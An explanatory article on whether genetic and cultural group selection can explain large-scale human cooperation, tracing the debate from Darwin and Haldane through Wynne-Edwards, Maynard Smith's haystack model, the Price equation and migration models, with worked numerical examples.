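# Group selection and cultural group selection as explanations of large-scale human cooperation

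## The puzzle of cooperation in large groups

Group selection is an evolutionary process in which a trait becomes more common because groups that have a lot of it survive, grow or reproduce better than groups that have little. The genetic version changes gene frequencies, while cultural group selection spreads norms, which are learned standards of behaviour that a community shares and enforces. Biologists, anthropologists and economists have offered both as explanations of why humans, unusually, cooperate in very large groups, mostly with non-relatives whom they may never meet again. Most biologists came to regard the genetic version as too weak to matter much, and researchers of human evolution still disagree about the cultural version.

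### Why free riding pays

Cooperation is behaviour that benefits other members of a group. It is easy to explain when it also benefits the cooperator. A meerkat that stands guard, for example, gives up feeding time but also gets early warning of predators itself. Altruism is harder to explain because it lowers the actor's payoff by a cost c while raising the payoff of others by a benefit b. Evolutionary biologists measure both in fitness (reproductive success), while economists who run experiments usually measure them in money.

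Suppose ten farmers share an irrigation ditch. A farmer who spends a day repairing it gives up 1 unit of grain and adds 5 units to the total harvest. The farmers split this gain equally, so the day's work leaves him 0.5 units poorer, while the other nine gain 4.5 units between them. If all ten work, each ends up 4 units ahead, but a farmer who stays home while the other nine work ends up 4.5 units ahead. He is a free rider, someone who benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. If a thousand farmers shared a canal on the same terms, each would get back only 0.005 units from his own day's work.

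| Units of grain per farmer | 10 farmers | 1,000 farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Own share of what one's work produces | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Net cost of working | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| Payoff if everyone works | 4 | 4 |
| Payoff to a lone free rider | 4.5 | 4.995 |
| Payoff if nobody works | 0 | 0 |

Each farmer gains as much from universal cooperation in the large group as in the small one, but the temptation to free ride is greater. The free rider's advantage nearly doubles, while the harm to each of the others falls from half a unit to a two-hundredth of a unit, too little to notice. In a group of four the problem does not arise, because each farmer's share of the benefit from their own work (1.25) exceeds the cost of the work.

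Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, a review of how group size affects the evolution of helping, explain that when every contribution adds the same amount to the group's output, the contributor's direct benefit shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is group size. Returns are rarely this constant in practice. African wild dogs, for example, seem to need a minimum number of hunters before cooperative hunting yields more energy than it uses, so an extra helper can add more to a medium-sized group than to a tiny one. But returns eventually diminish, and in very large groups the contributor's share is close to nothing. If payoffs translate into offspring, free riders in every such group leave more descendants than contributors, and contributing dies out even though everyone would be better off if it persisted.

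### Kin selection

The oldest standard answer is that altruists help their relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for altruism can spread when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the actor and those who benefit, b is their gain and c is the actor's loss. Relatedness is 0.5 between full siblings, 0.25 between half-siblings and 0.125 between first cousins. A full sibling has an even chance of having inherited the same gene, so a gene for helping full siblings can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

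In the group of ten, a day of work gives each of the other farmers 0.5 units at a net cost of 0.5 to the worker, so it satisfies Hamilton's rule if at least three of the others are the worker's siblings. On the canal, each of the others receives only 0.005 units and the net cost is 0.995, so the worker would need at least 399 siblings among them.

Some animals do cooperate in large groups. Honeybees die defending colonies of many thousands, and Powers and Lehmann attribute this to the small number of reproducing individuals. Workers descended from one or a few queens stay closely related however large the colony grows. In human groups many people reproduce, so average relatedness drops quickly as the groups take in more families.

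The r in Hamilton's rule can measure more than kinship, which makes it useful for comparing other explanations of cooperation. Henrich (2003), in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, derives a general version in which r measures how well being an altruist predicts being among other altruists. Shared descent can make r positive, and so can any other arrangement that directs the benefits of altruism towards fellow altruists, though such an arrangement lasts only while free riders cannot get those benefits too. Henrich's extreme case is the "green beard", an imaginary gene that gives its bearers a green beard and a tendency to help others who have one. The gene spreads until a mutation produces the beard without the tendency to help. Reciprocity and reputation are subtler ways of directing help to those who help, and both depend on information that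 becomes harder to get as groups grow.

### Direct reciprocity

Two people who meet repeatedly can make their help depend on whether the other has helped before. Suppose they meet only once, and each can give up c so that the other gains b. Each ends up with b − c if both help and nothing if both refuse, while someone who takes help without giving any gets the full b. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of the problem. With enough further meetings, helping can become the better choice, because someone who refuses now loses future help. Tit for tat, a simple conditional strategy, means helping at the first meeting and then doing whatever the partner did last time.

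Remembering how each partner has behaved is hard when there are many of them. In one experiment that Powers and Lehmann describe, people had to remember whether each of 15 group members had last cooperated or not, and got 24 per cent of the answers wrong. Guessing would have got about 50 per cent wrong, so they had in effect forgotten about half of what they had seen.

Better memory would not solve the problem of free riding on a shared project such as the canal, because a farmer who stops work to punish one free rider punishes everybody else too. In 1988 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson modelled this situation as repeated cooperation in groups of varying size, where reciprocators keep cooperating as long as enough of the others cooperated in the previous round. When groups form at random, the only such rule that resists free riders is the strictest one, which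 stops cooperation as soon as anyone defects, because any tolerance lets a free rider benefit from the others' work without contributing.

The strict rule, however, has difficulty spreading when reciprocators are rare. A reciprocator gains only in a group made up entirely of reciprocators, and otherwise takes a loss in the first round. If reciprocators make up a fraction p of the population, the chance that all n − 1 companions are reciprocators is p to the power n − 1. If lasting cooperation is worth a hundred times the first-round loss, reciprocators in pairs do better than defectors once they make up about 1 per cent of the population. In groups of ten they must make up about 60 per cent, and in groups of a hundred about 95 per cent. Henrich puts the practical limit of Boyd and Richerson's result at about ten people, and adds that some kinship among group members, which allows reciprocity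 to spread in pairs, hardly helps in larger groups.

Later work has loosened this limit without removing it. Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, point out that the earlier models assume relatives are spread too evenly across groups. In real populations relatives cluster, so a few groups contain many carriers of the same gene. When models include this clustering, modest relatedness is enough to start cooperation even in large groups, provided that reciprocators cooperate even when only a small fraction of the group does. Strategies that require nearly everyone to cooperate still need high relatedness.

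In *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, Takezawa and Price (2010) object to the all-or-nothing response and argue that reciprocity does better when people adjust their contributions gradually to the average of the others. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) included a graded response in the simulations for *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, a version of tit for tat that cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated last time. (A zero-determinant strategy ties the other players' average payoff to the player's own by a fixed formula.) Generous strategies were the most common in groups of fewer than six, but selfish ones still prevailed in larger groups.

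### Indirect reciprocity

People also help those who have helped somebody else. The return comes from third parties who know the helper's reputation, so the same two people need never meet twice. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled this by giving each player a score that rises by one when they help and falls by one when they refuse. Players decide whether to help based on the other player's score. In a simplified version of the model, cooperation can last only if q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing the other player's reputation. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with q in place of relatedness.

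People in larger groups know a smaller share of the other members. In one set of simulations by Nowak and Sigmund, about ten randomly chosen players observed each act, so about half of a group of 20 saw it, but only about a tenth of a group of 100. Every player had about 20 interactions in a lifetime, whatever the size of the group. Averaged over time, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. Henrich cites these figures as evidence that reputation cannot sustain large-scale cooperation.

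That conclusion depends on the number of observers being fixed. If the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation stays the same as the group grows, indirect reciprocity can work in groups of any size, as economists have known since the early 1990s. Nowak and Sigmund believe that language greatly helped spread such knowledge, and they consider indirect reciprocity a decisive step in the evolution of human societies.

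Powers and Lehmann doubt that information about reputations stays reliable as groups grow. In a larger group, news of a stranger passes through more people and picks up errors or lies along the way, and the experiments that show gossip working well used groups of about ten. Hearing several reports improves accuracy, but Powers and Lehmann expect this gain to reach a limit. They also cite models in which cooperation on joint projects declines with group size even when everyone's reputation is common knowledge, because a contributor cannot withhold help from one person without withholding it from the others. Online markets, where strangers rely on ratings to trade with each other, are a counterexample, but building and policing a rating system itself requires large-scale cooperation.

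Punishment is the obvious remedy. A village of any size could make working the better choice by fining each idle farmer more than the net loss from a day's work. But somebody has to take on the burden of collecting the fines, and leaving that to others is also free riding.

### Two facts to explain

People cooperate on a scale that other mammals do not reach. They fight wars, dig canals and build roads with large numbers of non-relatives. According to *Human group size puzzle*, the largest groups in conflicts between animal groups number around 20 in hyenas, at most 200 in chimpanzees and a couple of hundred in baboons, and only some of the members fight. People also help strangers when they seem to gain nothing from it. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, review laboratory games in which anonymous players meet once and many cooperate even though they could earn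 more by keeping their money. Some researchers regard this generosity as a misfiring of instincts that evolved in small groups.

Henrich argues that a good explanation of large-scale human cooperation must include something unique to humans. Kin selection and reciprocity also operate in other mammals, so if they were enough to produce cooperation among thousands of strangers, chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins should cooperate on that scale too.

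Human societies also differ in how widely their members cooperate and in what they cooperate on. According to Henrich, purely genetic accounts have failed to explain this variation, both between societies and between areas of life within one society. A psychology common to the whole species cannot explain these differences by itself. It would have to respond to something that varies from place to place, such as local ecology or norms.

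Researchers disagree about how much of the variation in cooperation between societies is cultural. Economic games played around the world have shown large differences between societies, but Raihani and Bshary report later studies that found similarly large differences between communities within a single culture and traced them to demography and ecology. Many of the earlier comparisons had sampled only one or a few communities per culture.

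### Genetic and cultural group selection

Genetic group selection is a change in gene frequencies that occurs because some groups survive or reproduce better than others. In the farmers' case, a village where everyone works earns 4 units a head and a village of free riders earns nothing. Free riders still do best inside any mixed village, but if villages differ enough in their genetic make-up, the success of the hard-working ones can outweigh the losses that workers suffer within their own villages. This condition is hard to meet because people marry and move between groups, which mixes their genes, and large groups tend to be genetically similar to one another to begin with. Raihani and Bshary, like most writers on the subject, consider the necessary genetic differences unrealistic for humans.

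Cultural group selection relies on the same competition between groups, but the groups differ in what their members have learned. Richerson et al. (2003) define culture as information that people acquire from others by imitation or teaching and store in their brains, or in books and the like. A newcomer keeps her genes but can learn the local rules, and her neighbours will probably make sure she does. Two villages can therefore exchange brides for generations and still differ in whether everyone helps repair the canal.

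Smith's (2020) critical review, *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, describes the theory as having two stages. First, social learning and sanctions make behaviour uniform and stable within each group. Competition between groups then favours those with more cooperative norms. This competition does not require deaths, because a successful group may grow faster, attract migrants or be copied by its neighbours.

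Genetic and cultural group selection both treat competition between groups as decisive, and both require groups to differ. They disagree about what is inherited, and so about whether the relevant differences are in genes or in norms. Evidence that neighbouring peoples are genetically similar therefore counts heavily against genetic group selection, but not against cultural group selection if the peoples' norms differ.

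Some authors combine genetic and cultural inheritance. Henrich proposes that cultural group selection first spread cooperative norms. In his account, natural selection then favoured genes suited to life under those norms, including genes for cooperative dispositions that would not have spread without them.

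## From Darwin's tribes to the rejection of group selection, 1871 to 1976

### Darwin's two tribes

The idea that cooperative groups win out over others goes back to Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871). Darwin imagined two tribes of early humans competing in the same country. If one had more courageous, sympathetic and faithful members, who warned and defended each other, it would conquer the other. In time it would lose to a tribe with still more of these qualities, and so these qualities would slowly spread through the world. According to Hale's *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, Darwin was replying to Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, who had denied in 1869 that natural selection could account for human morality.

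Darwin himself asked how so many members of a single tribe could have acquired these virtues in the first place. A man who would rather die than betray his comrades often left no children, and the bravest men, who went to the front in war, died in larger numbers than the rest. Darwin therefore thought it unlikely that natural selection within a tribe could make such men more common. This is the free-rider problem, except that the cooperators lose their lives in battle instead of grain.

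Darwin suggested two ways around this problem, both within the tribe. People would learn that those who help usually get help in return, and they would want praise and fear blame. A man who gave his life for glory might do his tribe more good through his example than by leaving children who inherited his character. Returning to competition between tribes, Darwin wrote that a high standard of morality gives a man and his children little or no advantage over others in the tribe, but gives the tribe an immense advantage over other tribes. He did not try to calculate whether the gain between tribes could make up for the loss within them.

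His account also mixed inheritance with learning. He knew nothing of genes and believed that habits kept up over many generations could become hereditary. Yet he thought that nations succeeded mainly because of their "arts", which people can copy. Elsewhere in the book he judged that human groups differ much more in their customs than in their bodies, a remark that advocates of cultural group selection later took up.

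### Haldane's algebra

Sixty years later, the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane (1932) put the problem into algebra in *The Causes of Evolution*. He considered a tribe of N people who mate at random. An altruist has a fraction k fewer children than the other members. If a fraction x of the tribe are altruists, everyone in it has a fraction Kx more children.

A lone altruist makes up 1/N of the tribe, so he raises everyone's number of children, including his own, by K/N. If a single copy of the gene is enough to make someone an altruist, the gene gains copies only when K/N is greater than k, that is, when K/k is greater than N. Suppose that altruism reduces a person's number of children by 2 per cent and that a tribe made up only of altruists would have 50 per cent more children. K/k is then 25, so a lone altruist comes out ahead in a tribe of 20 but not in a tribe of 30. In the tribe of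 20, he is like the farmer in a group of four, whose own share of the harvest makes his work worthwhile.

The condition is easier to meet if the gene is recessive, so that only people with two copies behave altruistically. K/k then has to exceed only the square root of N. In a tribe of 100 with one altruist, random mating implies about 18 others who carry a single copy. They benefit from his altruism without making any sacrifice, so they pass on more copies of the gene. With the same figures as before, the gene would gain copies in any tribe of fewer than 625 people.

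But a gene for altruism can gain copies while its share of the tribe falls, because the other members get the same benefit without making the sacrifice and so multiply faster. Haldane saw one way for its share to rise. When a growing tribe splits, one part may by luck receive most of the altruists. This is common only in very small groups. If a tribe has eight adults, half of them altruists, and splits at random into two equal parts, all the altruists end up together about once in 35 times. In a tribe of 40, the chance is about one in 69 billion. Even in a tribe made up entirely of altruists, a mutation back to selfishness can spread. Haldane doubted that humans have many genes for "absolute altruism", and argued that any they do have must have spread when people lived in small groups that married among themselves.

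In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, W. D. Hamilton (1963) thought that if altruists' share of a tribe keeps falling, their numbers must eventually fall too. The only way he could see to avoid this was for tribes to be repeatedly reshuffled so that altruists ended up together. He also expected selection between groups to be slow compared with selection between individuals. Asher (2025) notes in *Ronald Fisher and group selection* that Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, had made the same point in 1930. Fisher added that human generations are so long that group selection would have needed an immense period to produce human self-sacrifice.

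### Wynne-Edwards and the good of the group

Few biologists paid attention to this algebra, and many explained animal behavior by its benefit to the species. In 1956 Julian Huxley explained in this way why animals rarely use dangerous weapons in fights with their own species. The British biologist John Maynard Smith later said this was probably the most common explanation.

The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards turned the habit into an explicit theory in his 1962 book *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour*. He held that animals keep their numbers low enough not to exhaust their food. He thought that territories, dominance hierarchies and mass gatherings let a population gauge how crowded it was and adjust its breeding. In *Return of the Group*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny explains that, in this theory, group selection favoured such restraint because populations without it would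 tend to destroy their own food supply and die out.

An animal that kept breeding at full speed while its neighbours held back would leave more offspring than they did. Wynne-Edwards knew this, according to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a series of essays by the biologist David Sloan Wilson. But the historical essay *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (2012) finds nothing in his scenario that would stop such cheats from undermining the group.

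The ornithologist David Lack replied that restraint can benefit the individual. If a pair of birds can find food for only five chicks but lays eight eggs, the chicks go hungry and perhaps only three survive. A pair that lays five eggs therefore leaves more descendants. Individual selection can then explain small clutches without group selection.

Many biologists still liked the book. Maynard Smith recalled in a filmed interview for Web of Stories that his colleagues "swallowed it whole", apart from the population geneticists and a few others such as Lack. Some students were less impressed. In his memoir *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*, Geoff Parker, who was then at Bristol and already distrusted talk of "advantage to the species", describes his horror at discovering the book.

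### The haystack model

Maynard Smith discussed the book one evening in Oxford with Lack, Niko Tinbergen and Arthur Cain. He told Web of Stories that they agreed Wynne-Edwards's idea was "interesting but false" and Hamilton's was right, and that they coined the term "kin selection" to distinguish the two. *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (Maynard Smith 1964), the three-page paper that followed, contains the most famous model in the controversy. For group selection to work in this model, groups must stay isolated for a time, because restrained animals disappear from mixed groups. One or a few founders must start each group, or no group would ever consist only of restrained animals. Finally, a group that has eaten all its food must not be able to move straight on to its neighbours' supply.

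He met these conditions by imagining mice that live only in haystacks, each colonised by a single fertilised female. She carries two copies of every gene and her mate's sperm supplies two more, so each stack starts with four copies. Each copy is either docile or aggressive, and the docile mice are the altruists. If a fraction p of the copies in the whole population are docile, the chance that all four founding copies are docile is p⁴.

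The mice then breed inside the stack for several generations. If even one of the four founding copies of the gene is aggressive, the aggressive gene replaces the docile one. By the end of the season, every stack is therefore either all docile or all aggressive. The docile stacks contain more mice because docile mice do not overuse their food.

Finally, all the mice leave, mate at random across the whole population, and the fertilised females start colonies in new stacks. If a docile stack sends out R times as many mice as an aggressive one, the new frequency of the docile gene is Rp⁴ / (Rp⁴ + 1 − p⁴).

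Suppose that half of all copies of the gene are docile and that docile stacks produce twice as many mice. On average, one stack in 16 has only docile founders. Every 16 stacks start with 32 docile copies, and the 28 that share a stack with an aggressive copy leave no descendants. The one docile stack sends out twice as many mice as each of the other fifteen, so the docile gene falls from 50 per cent to 2/17, or about 12 per cent. In the next round only about one stack in 5,200 is all docile, and the gene falls to 0.04 per cent.

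| Docile copies in the population | Stacks with only docile founders | Output of a docile stack, relative to an aggressive one, needed for the docile gene to hold its ground |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 1,111 times |
| 50% | 6.25% | 15 times |
| 90% | 66% | 4.7 times |
| 99% | 96% | 4.1 times |

The docile gene has almost no chance of spreading when it is rare, since it survives only in stacks where all four copies are docile. Even when nearly every mouse is docile, the aggressive gene can spread, because a rare aggressive copy usually lands in a stack with three docile ones and replaces them all. If docile and aggressive stacks produced equally many mice, the aggressive gene's share would quadruple each round. The share would still double if docile stacks produced twice as many, and would stop growing only if they produced about four times as many.

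Critics have often called Maynard Smith's model biased against group selection. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* defends it, arguing that he seems to have chosen conditions he thought would favour group selection. Starting each stack with a single female is indeed about as favourable to altruists as possible, but the model also assumes that aggressive mice always take over a mixed stack completely, which hurts altruists. Wilson, writing for Prosocial World, calls this assumption the worst case and reworks the model so that the rate at which selfish mice replace altruists depends on Hamilton's benefit (b) and cost (c).

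Altruism can spread if the mice leave their stacks before the selfish ones have finished replacing the altruists. Suppose four mice, drawn at random, found each stack, each mouse carries one copy of the gene, and the mice leave after a single generation of helping. A mouse has one offspring on average without any help. An altruist gives up 0.1 offspring (c) and adds 0.5 (b), shared equally across the stack. In a stack that is half altruists, the altruists have 1.15 offspring each and the selfish mice 1.25, so the altruists' share falls from 50 to 47.9 per cent. It falls in every other mixed stack too. But stacks with more altruists produce more mice, and if half of all founders were altruists, their share of the whole population rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent. In this version, altruism spreads whenever b is more than 4c.

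### Williams on adaptation

The American biologist George C. Williams attacked the evidence for group selection rather than its mechanics. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) he argued that a trait that benefits a group need not have evolved for that purpose. If every deer in a herd runs fast because slow deer get eaten, the herd is also fast, which may help it survive, but its speed is a by-product of adaptations in individual deer. Williams wanted biologists to call a trait a group adaptation only when selection between individuals could not explain it.

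He regarded the sex ratio as a good test. A population that needs to grow quickly would do best with many females and few males, because one male can fertilise many females. Fisher had argued that selection between individuals should produce roughly equal numbers, because parents who produce more of the rarer sex have more grandchildren. Most species have about as many males as females, as Fisher's argument predicts, rather than the ratio that would be best for the group.

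Williams's book did much to make group selection unpopular. Its argument was partly about the burden of proof, and Williams wrote that he was giving reasons for doubting "a priori" that group selection was effective. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* goes further and calls this part of the book advocacy, a mixture of appeals to simplicity and speculative stories about individual advantage. Still, it was fair of Williams to require that anyone claiming a group adaptation first rule out individual advantage, and most of Wynne-Edwards's examples did not meet that requirement.

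### How many selfish migrants?

In 1976 Maynard Smith returned to the subject in a review, this time considering groups that last for many generations. As *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016) summarises his requirements, such groups must be able to "reproduce", by splitting or by sending out small parties of founders, and they must sometimes die out. He reduced the outcome to a single number, M, which is the number of successful selfish migrants that a group sends out after selfishness takes hold in it and before the group dies out. A migrant is successful if its descendants take over another group. Altruism can last only if M is less than one.

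Selfishness spreads among groups like an infectious disease if each selfish group infects, on average, more than one other before it dies out. Suppose a selfish group survives for 20 generations. If one of its migrants infects another group every 10 generations, then M, the number of groups it infects, is 2 and selfish groups multiply. If this happens every 40 generations, M is 0.5 and selfishness dies out faster than it spreads. If it happens every generation, selfishness will spread unless selfish groups die out within a generation on average, which is hard to imagine for human groups that regularly exchange marriage partners.

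Other theorists reached similar results in the 1970s. Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz (2002), in *The Co-evolution of Individual Behaviors and Social Institutions*, list several models, including the 1976 model, in which selection between individuals outweighs selection between groups except in special circumstances such as small groups or little migration. These circumstances matter because they keep groups genetically different, a difference geneticists measure with F_ST.

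By then it was no longer respectable to explain a trait merely as good for the group. But Kramer and Meunier (2016) point out in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* that the critics had refuted the belief that group selection easily prevails over individual selection, not the theoretical plausibility of group selection. Maynard Smith also accepted, in his Web of Stories interview, that selection between groups can be effective if the members of each group are genetically very alike and the groups differ from one another. Whether early human groups ever came close to these conditions depended on how many people moved between them and how often whole groups died out, and a model of mice in haystacks could not provide estimates of either.

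## Why group selection weakens with group size and migration, 1970 to 1990

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits the change in a trait's frequency into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences between members of the same group. Biologists could use it to compare Darwin's tribes, Haldane's altruists and Maynard Smith's mice, and to calculate how much groups must differ before altruism spreads. Over the next twenty years, they also calculated how quickly large group size and migration erase those differences.

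### The Price equation

Imagine two villages of ten people. The first has eight altruists and the second has two. To keep the sums simple, each child has one parent and takes after that parent. People would have one child each without any help. An altruist gives up 0.1 children (c) and adds 0.5 (b), which all ten villagers, including the altruist, share equally. These are the costs and benefits from Wilson's version of the haystack model. If x is 1 for an altruist and 0 for an egoist, and p is the share of altruists in the village, a villager's number of children is

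w = w₀ − c·x + b·p

where w₀ is the one child that people have without help.

| | Village 1 | Village 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists among the parents | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Children per altruist | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Children per egoist | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.16 |
| Total children | 13.2 | 10.8 | 24 |
| Altruists among the children | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

As in Wilson's haystacks, altruists lose ground within each group but gain ground overall.

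Each altruist adds b children to the village total and subtracts c, so the average villager has w₀ + (b − c)·p children, where p is the village's share of altruists. The between-group part of the change is the covariance, across villages, between p and the average number of children. It equals (b − c)·V_B, where V_B is the variance of p between villages. The two villages' shares each lie 0.3 from the overall average of 0.5, so V_B is 0.3² = 0.09. With b − c = 0.4, the between-group part is 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036.

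People within one village all receive the same help, so altruists and egoists there differ only in the cost. Selection against altruists is proportional to c·p(1 − p), so it is strongest in an evenly mixed village and disappears in a village of only altruists or only egoists. The average of p(1 − p) over the villages is the within-group variance, V_W. Here it is 0.16, so the within-group part is −0.1 × 0.16 = −0.016.

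Adding the two parts gives the Price equation for this case:

w̄·Δp̄ = (b − c)·V_B − c·V_W

Here w̄ is the average number of children in the whole population (1.2) and Δp̄ is the change in the overall share of altruists. The right-hand side is 0.02, so Δp̄ is 0.02 divided by 1.2, or about 0.017, which is the rise from 50 to 51.7 per cent in the table.

V_B and V_W add up to the total variance, V. The right-hand side is therefore also b·V_B − c·V, which is positive when

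F_ST = V_B / V > c/b

The American geneticist Sewall Wright devised F_ST to measure how far the groups in a population have diverged. It is 0 if all groups have the same share of altruists, and 1 if each group is all altruists or all egoists. In the two villages F_ST is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, which exceeds the c/b of 0.2, so altruism spreads. If the villages had six and four altruists instead of eight and two, F_ST would be 0.04 and the altruists' share would fall from 50 to 48.3 per cent.

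The equation is an accounting method, and its general form applies to anything whose frequency changes. Henrich remarks that one could use it to track hydrogen atoms in a cluster of galaxies. It gives the change over one generation, based on the differences that exist at the time. Whether altruism keeps spreading depends on F_ST in later generations.

### Group size

When people join groups at random, some groups still get more altruists than others by chance, but large groups differ less than small ones. Ten tosses of a coin often give seven heads or only three, while in a thousand tosses the share of heads is rarely outside 47 to 53 per cent. In random groups of n people, the between-group share of the variance is 1/n, so the condition F_ST > c/b becomes b/n > c.

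The altruist's own share of the benefit is b/n, so altruism spreads in random groups only if that share is greater than the cost to the altruist. The farmer's day of work meets this condition in a group of four but not in a group of ten. The total benefit must be more than ten times the cost in groups of ten, and more than a thousand times the cost in groups of a thousand.

Smith calls behaviour that passes this test weak altruism. Weak altruists do worse than the free riders in their group, but better than if they had not helped. Strong altruists would have done better by not helping, and strong altruism cannot spread in randomly formed groups of any size. It can spread only if groups differ by more than chance would produce, for example because children stay where their parents lived. Migration reduces these differences.

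### Migration

Henrich illustrates the effect with two groups of equal size, one all altruists and the other all egoists. F_ST starts at 1, so altruism spreads as long as b is greater than c. Then the groups exchange 5 per cent of their members every generation. After one generation, altruists make up 95 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. The gap shrinks from 100 percentage points to 90, and then by a tenth each generation. The between-group variance is the square of half the gap, so it falls by 19 per cent each generation, while the total variance stays at 0.25. The table shows the effect of migration without selection.

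| Generations of migration | Altruists in the two groups | Between-group variance | F_ST | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% and 0% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 95% and 5% | 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 83% and 17% | 0.11 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 67% and 33% | 0.03 | 0.12 | 8.2 |
| 40 | 51% and 49% | 0.00005 | 0.0002 | about 4,600 |

After four generations, or about a century, most of the variation lies within the groups. Selection within the groups would speed up the loss of variation between them, because egoists who move into the altruists' group have more children than the altruists do.

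In a real population the differences would not vanish completely. Some people happen to have many children and others none, so small groups drift apart by chance while migration pulls them back together. Wright worked out where the two forces balance when there are many groups and immigrants come from the population as a whole:

F_ST ≈ 1/(1 + 4Nm)

N is the number of breeding adults in a group, and m is the fraction who are immigrants in each generation. If m is 0.05, F_ST is about 0.167 when N is 25 and about 0.005 when N is 1,000. The benefit must then be more than 6 times the cost in the small groups and more than 201 times in the large ones.

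| b/c must exceed | m = 0.01 | m = 0.05 | m = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 25 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| N = 100 | 5 | 21 | 41 |
| N = 1,000 | 41 | 201 | 401 |

These thresholds are somewhat too strict for humans, because they treat a person as either having the gene or not, whereas people carry two copies of each gene. If each copy brings half of the cost and half of the benefit, the threshold falls to 1 + 2Nm. That is 3.5 instead of 6 for the small groups and 101 instead of 201 for the large ones, so the large groups still face a far higher threshold.

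Wright's formula depends only on Nm, the number of immigrants per generation. Groups of 25 and groups of 1,000 become equally distinct, with an F_ST of 0.2, if each takes in one immigrant per generation. That is 4 per cent of the smaller group and 0.1 per cent of the larger. Human groups are much more open than that. The immigration rates compiled in *Group Selection by Selective Emigration* (Rogers 1990) ran from about 5 per cent to more than 40 per cent among the !Kung, foragers of southern Africa. Henrich adds that genetic surveys of small-scale societies find only small differences between groups.

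### Where the extra children go

The condition F_ST > c/b assumes that costs and benefits simply add together, so that one altruist's help is worth the same whether or not others help. Wright's formula also requires selection to be too weak to disturb the balance between chance and migration. The most important assumption is that successful groups export their surplus, as in the two-village example, where all 13.2 of the first village's children counted in the next generation.

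If each village can feed only ten adults, most of this advantage disappears. In *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, Wade (1985) used the Price equation to relate the two situations. Under hard selection, groups contribute to the next generation in proportion to their output, as in the example. Under soft selection, each group contributes a fixed number regardless of its output, so the between-group part of the equation is zero and only the altruists' losses within their groups remain.

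The Canadian mathematician Peter Taylor analysed an intermediate case in 1992. In his model, a patch of land supports n breeding adults. Some of the young leave, and then the young natives and immigrants on each patch compete for the n places. When few leave, the animals on a patch are close relatives, which ought to help altruism. But the extra young that altruists help to raise also stay at home and compete with each other for places. Taylor found that the two effects cancel exactly, so altruism spreads only if b/n is greater than c, whatever the migration rate, just as in random groups.

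The strength of group selection in humans therefore depends largely on whether a successful group could take over new land, by settling empty country or driving out its neighbours. A village surrounded by equally strong neighbours would be closer to Taylor's patches.

### Models of extinction, emigration and splitting

In 1974 Bruce Levin and William Kilmer ran computer simulations in which an altruistic gene became less common within every group, but groups with few copies of it died out more often. The gene could usually spread only if groups had fewer than 25 breeding members, often closer to 10, and migration stayed below about 5 per cent per generation.

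James Crow and Kenichi Aoki (1982) instead assumed that groups with more altruists grow faster and that many genes influence the trait. Their model, a separate one by Aoki from the same year and one by Motoo Kimura from 1983 all led to a condition of the same form, which Rogers writes as c/b < F_ST/(1 − F_ST). Here b is the net gain of a group of altruists over a group of egoists, after subtracting the cost. If b is the gross benefit, as in the village example, the condition is again F_ST > c/b.

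Rogers studied a mechanism that Wright had proposed in 1932, in which successful groups spread their genes by sending out more emigrants. Wright believed that it worked best at intermediate levels of migration. In Rogers's model, a group's output of emigrants rises with its share of altruists, and every emigrant has the same chance of finding a place elsewhere. More migration helps the mechanism by opening more places for the extra emigrants, but hinders it by making the groups more alike.

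Rogers compared three patterns of migration to find out which effect was stronger. Immigrants came from anywhere in the population, from the four nearest groups on a grid, or from the two nearest groups on a circle. More migration helped altruism slightly in all three. With the first two patterns, the benefit altruism needed stayed within a factor of two of what it needed in random groups.

In theory, the circle was much more favorable, because groups on opposite sides of it can become very different. With 1,024 groups, the benefit needed was about 85 times smaller than in random groups. But the population would need tens of thousands of generations to get halfway to that level of difference, longer than our species has existed. In simulations with up to 100 groups and strong selection, the circle's advantage largely disappeared.

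Rogers concluded that under any plausible pattern of migration, helping can evolve only if the ratio of its benefit to its cost exceeds roughly the size of the group. Selection by emigration in groups of n is at an n-fold disadvantage compared with selection for help between full siblings. Rogers estimated that relatives migrating together might at best triple the differences between groups, which would do little to offset a fiftyfold or hundredfold disadvantage.

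He also thought that the comparison with siblings might be unfair to group selection. Help for kin has to reach only kin, which can make it more costly, while group selection works even if help goes to everyone nearby. If singling out relatives made help a hundred times as costly, group selection would do as well as kin selection in groups of a hundred. His model also left out genes that work well only in combination, which selection between groups can favor more easily than selection between individuals can.

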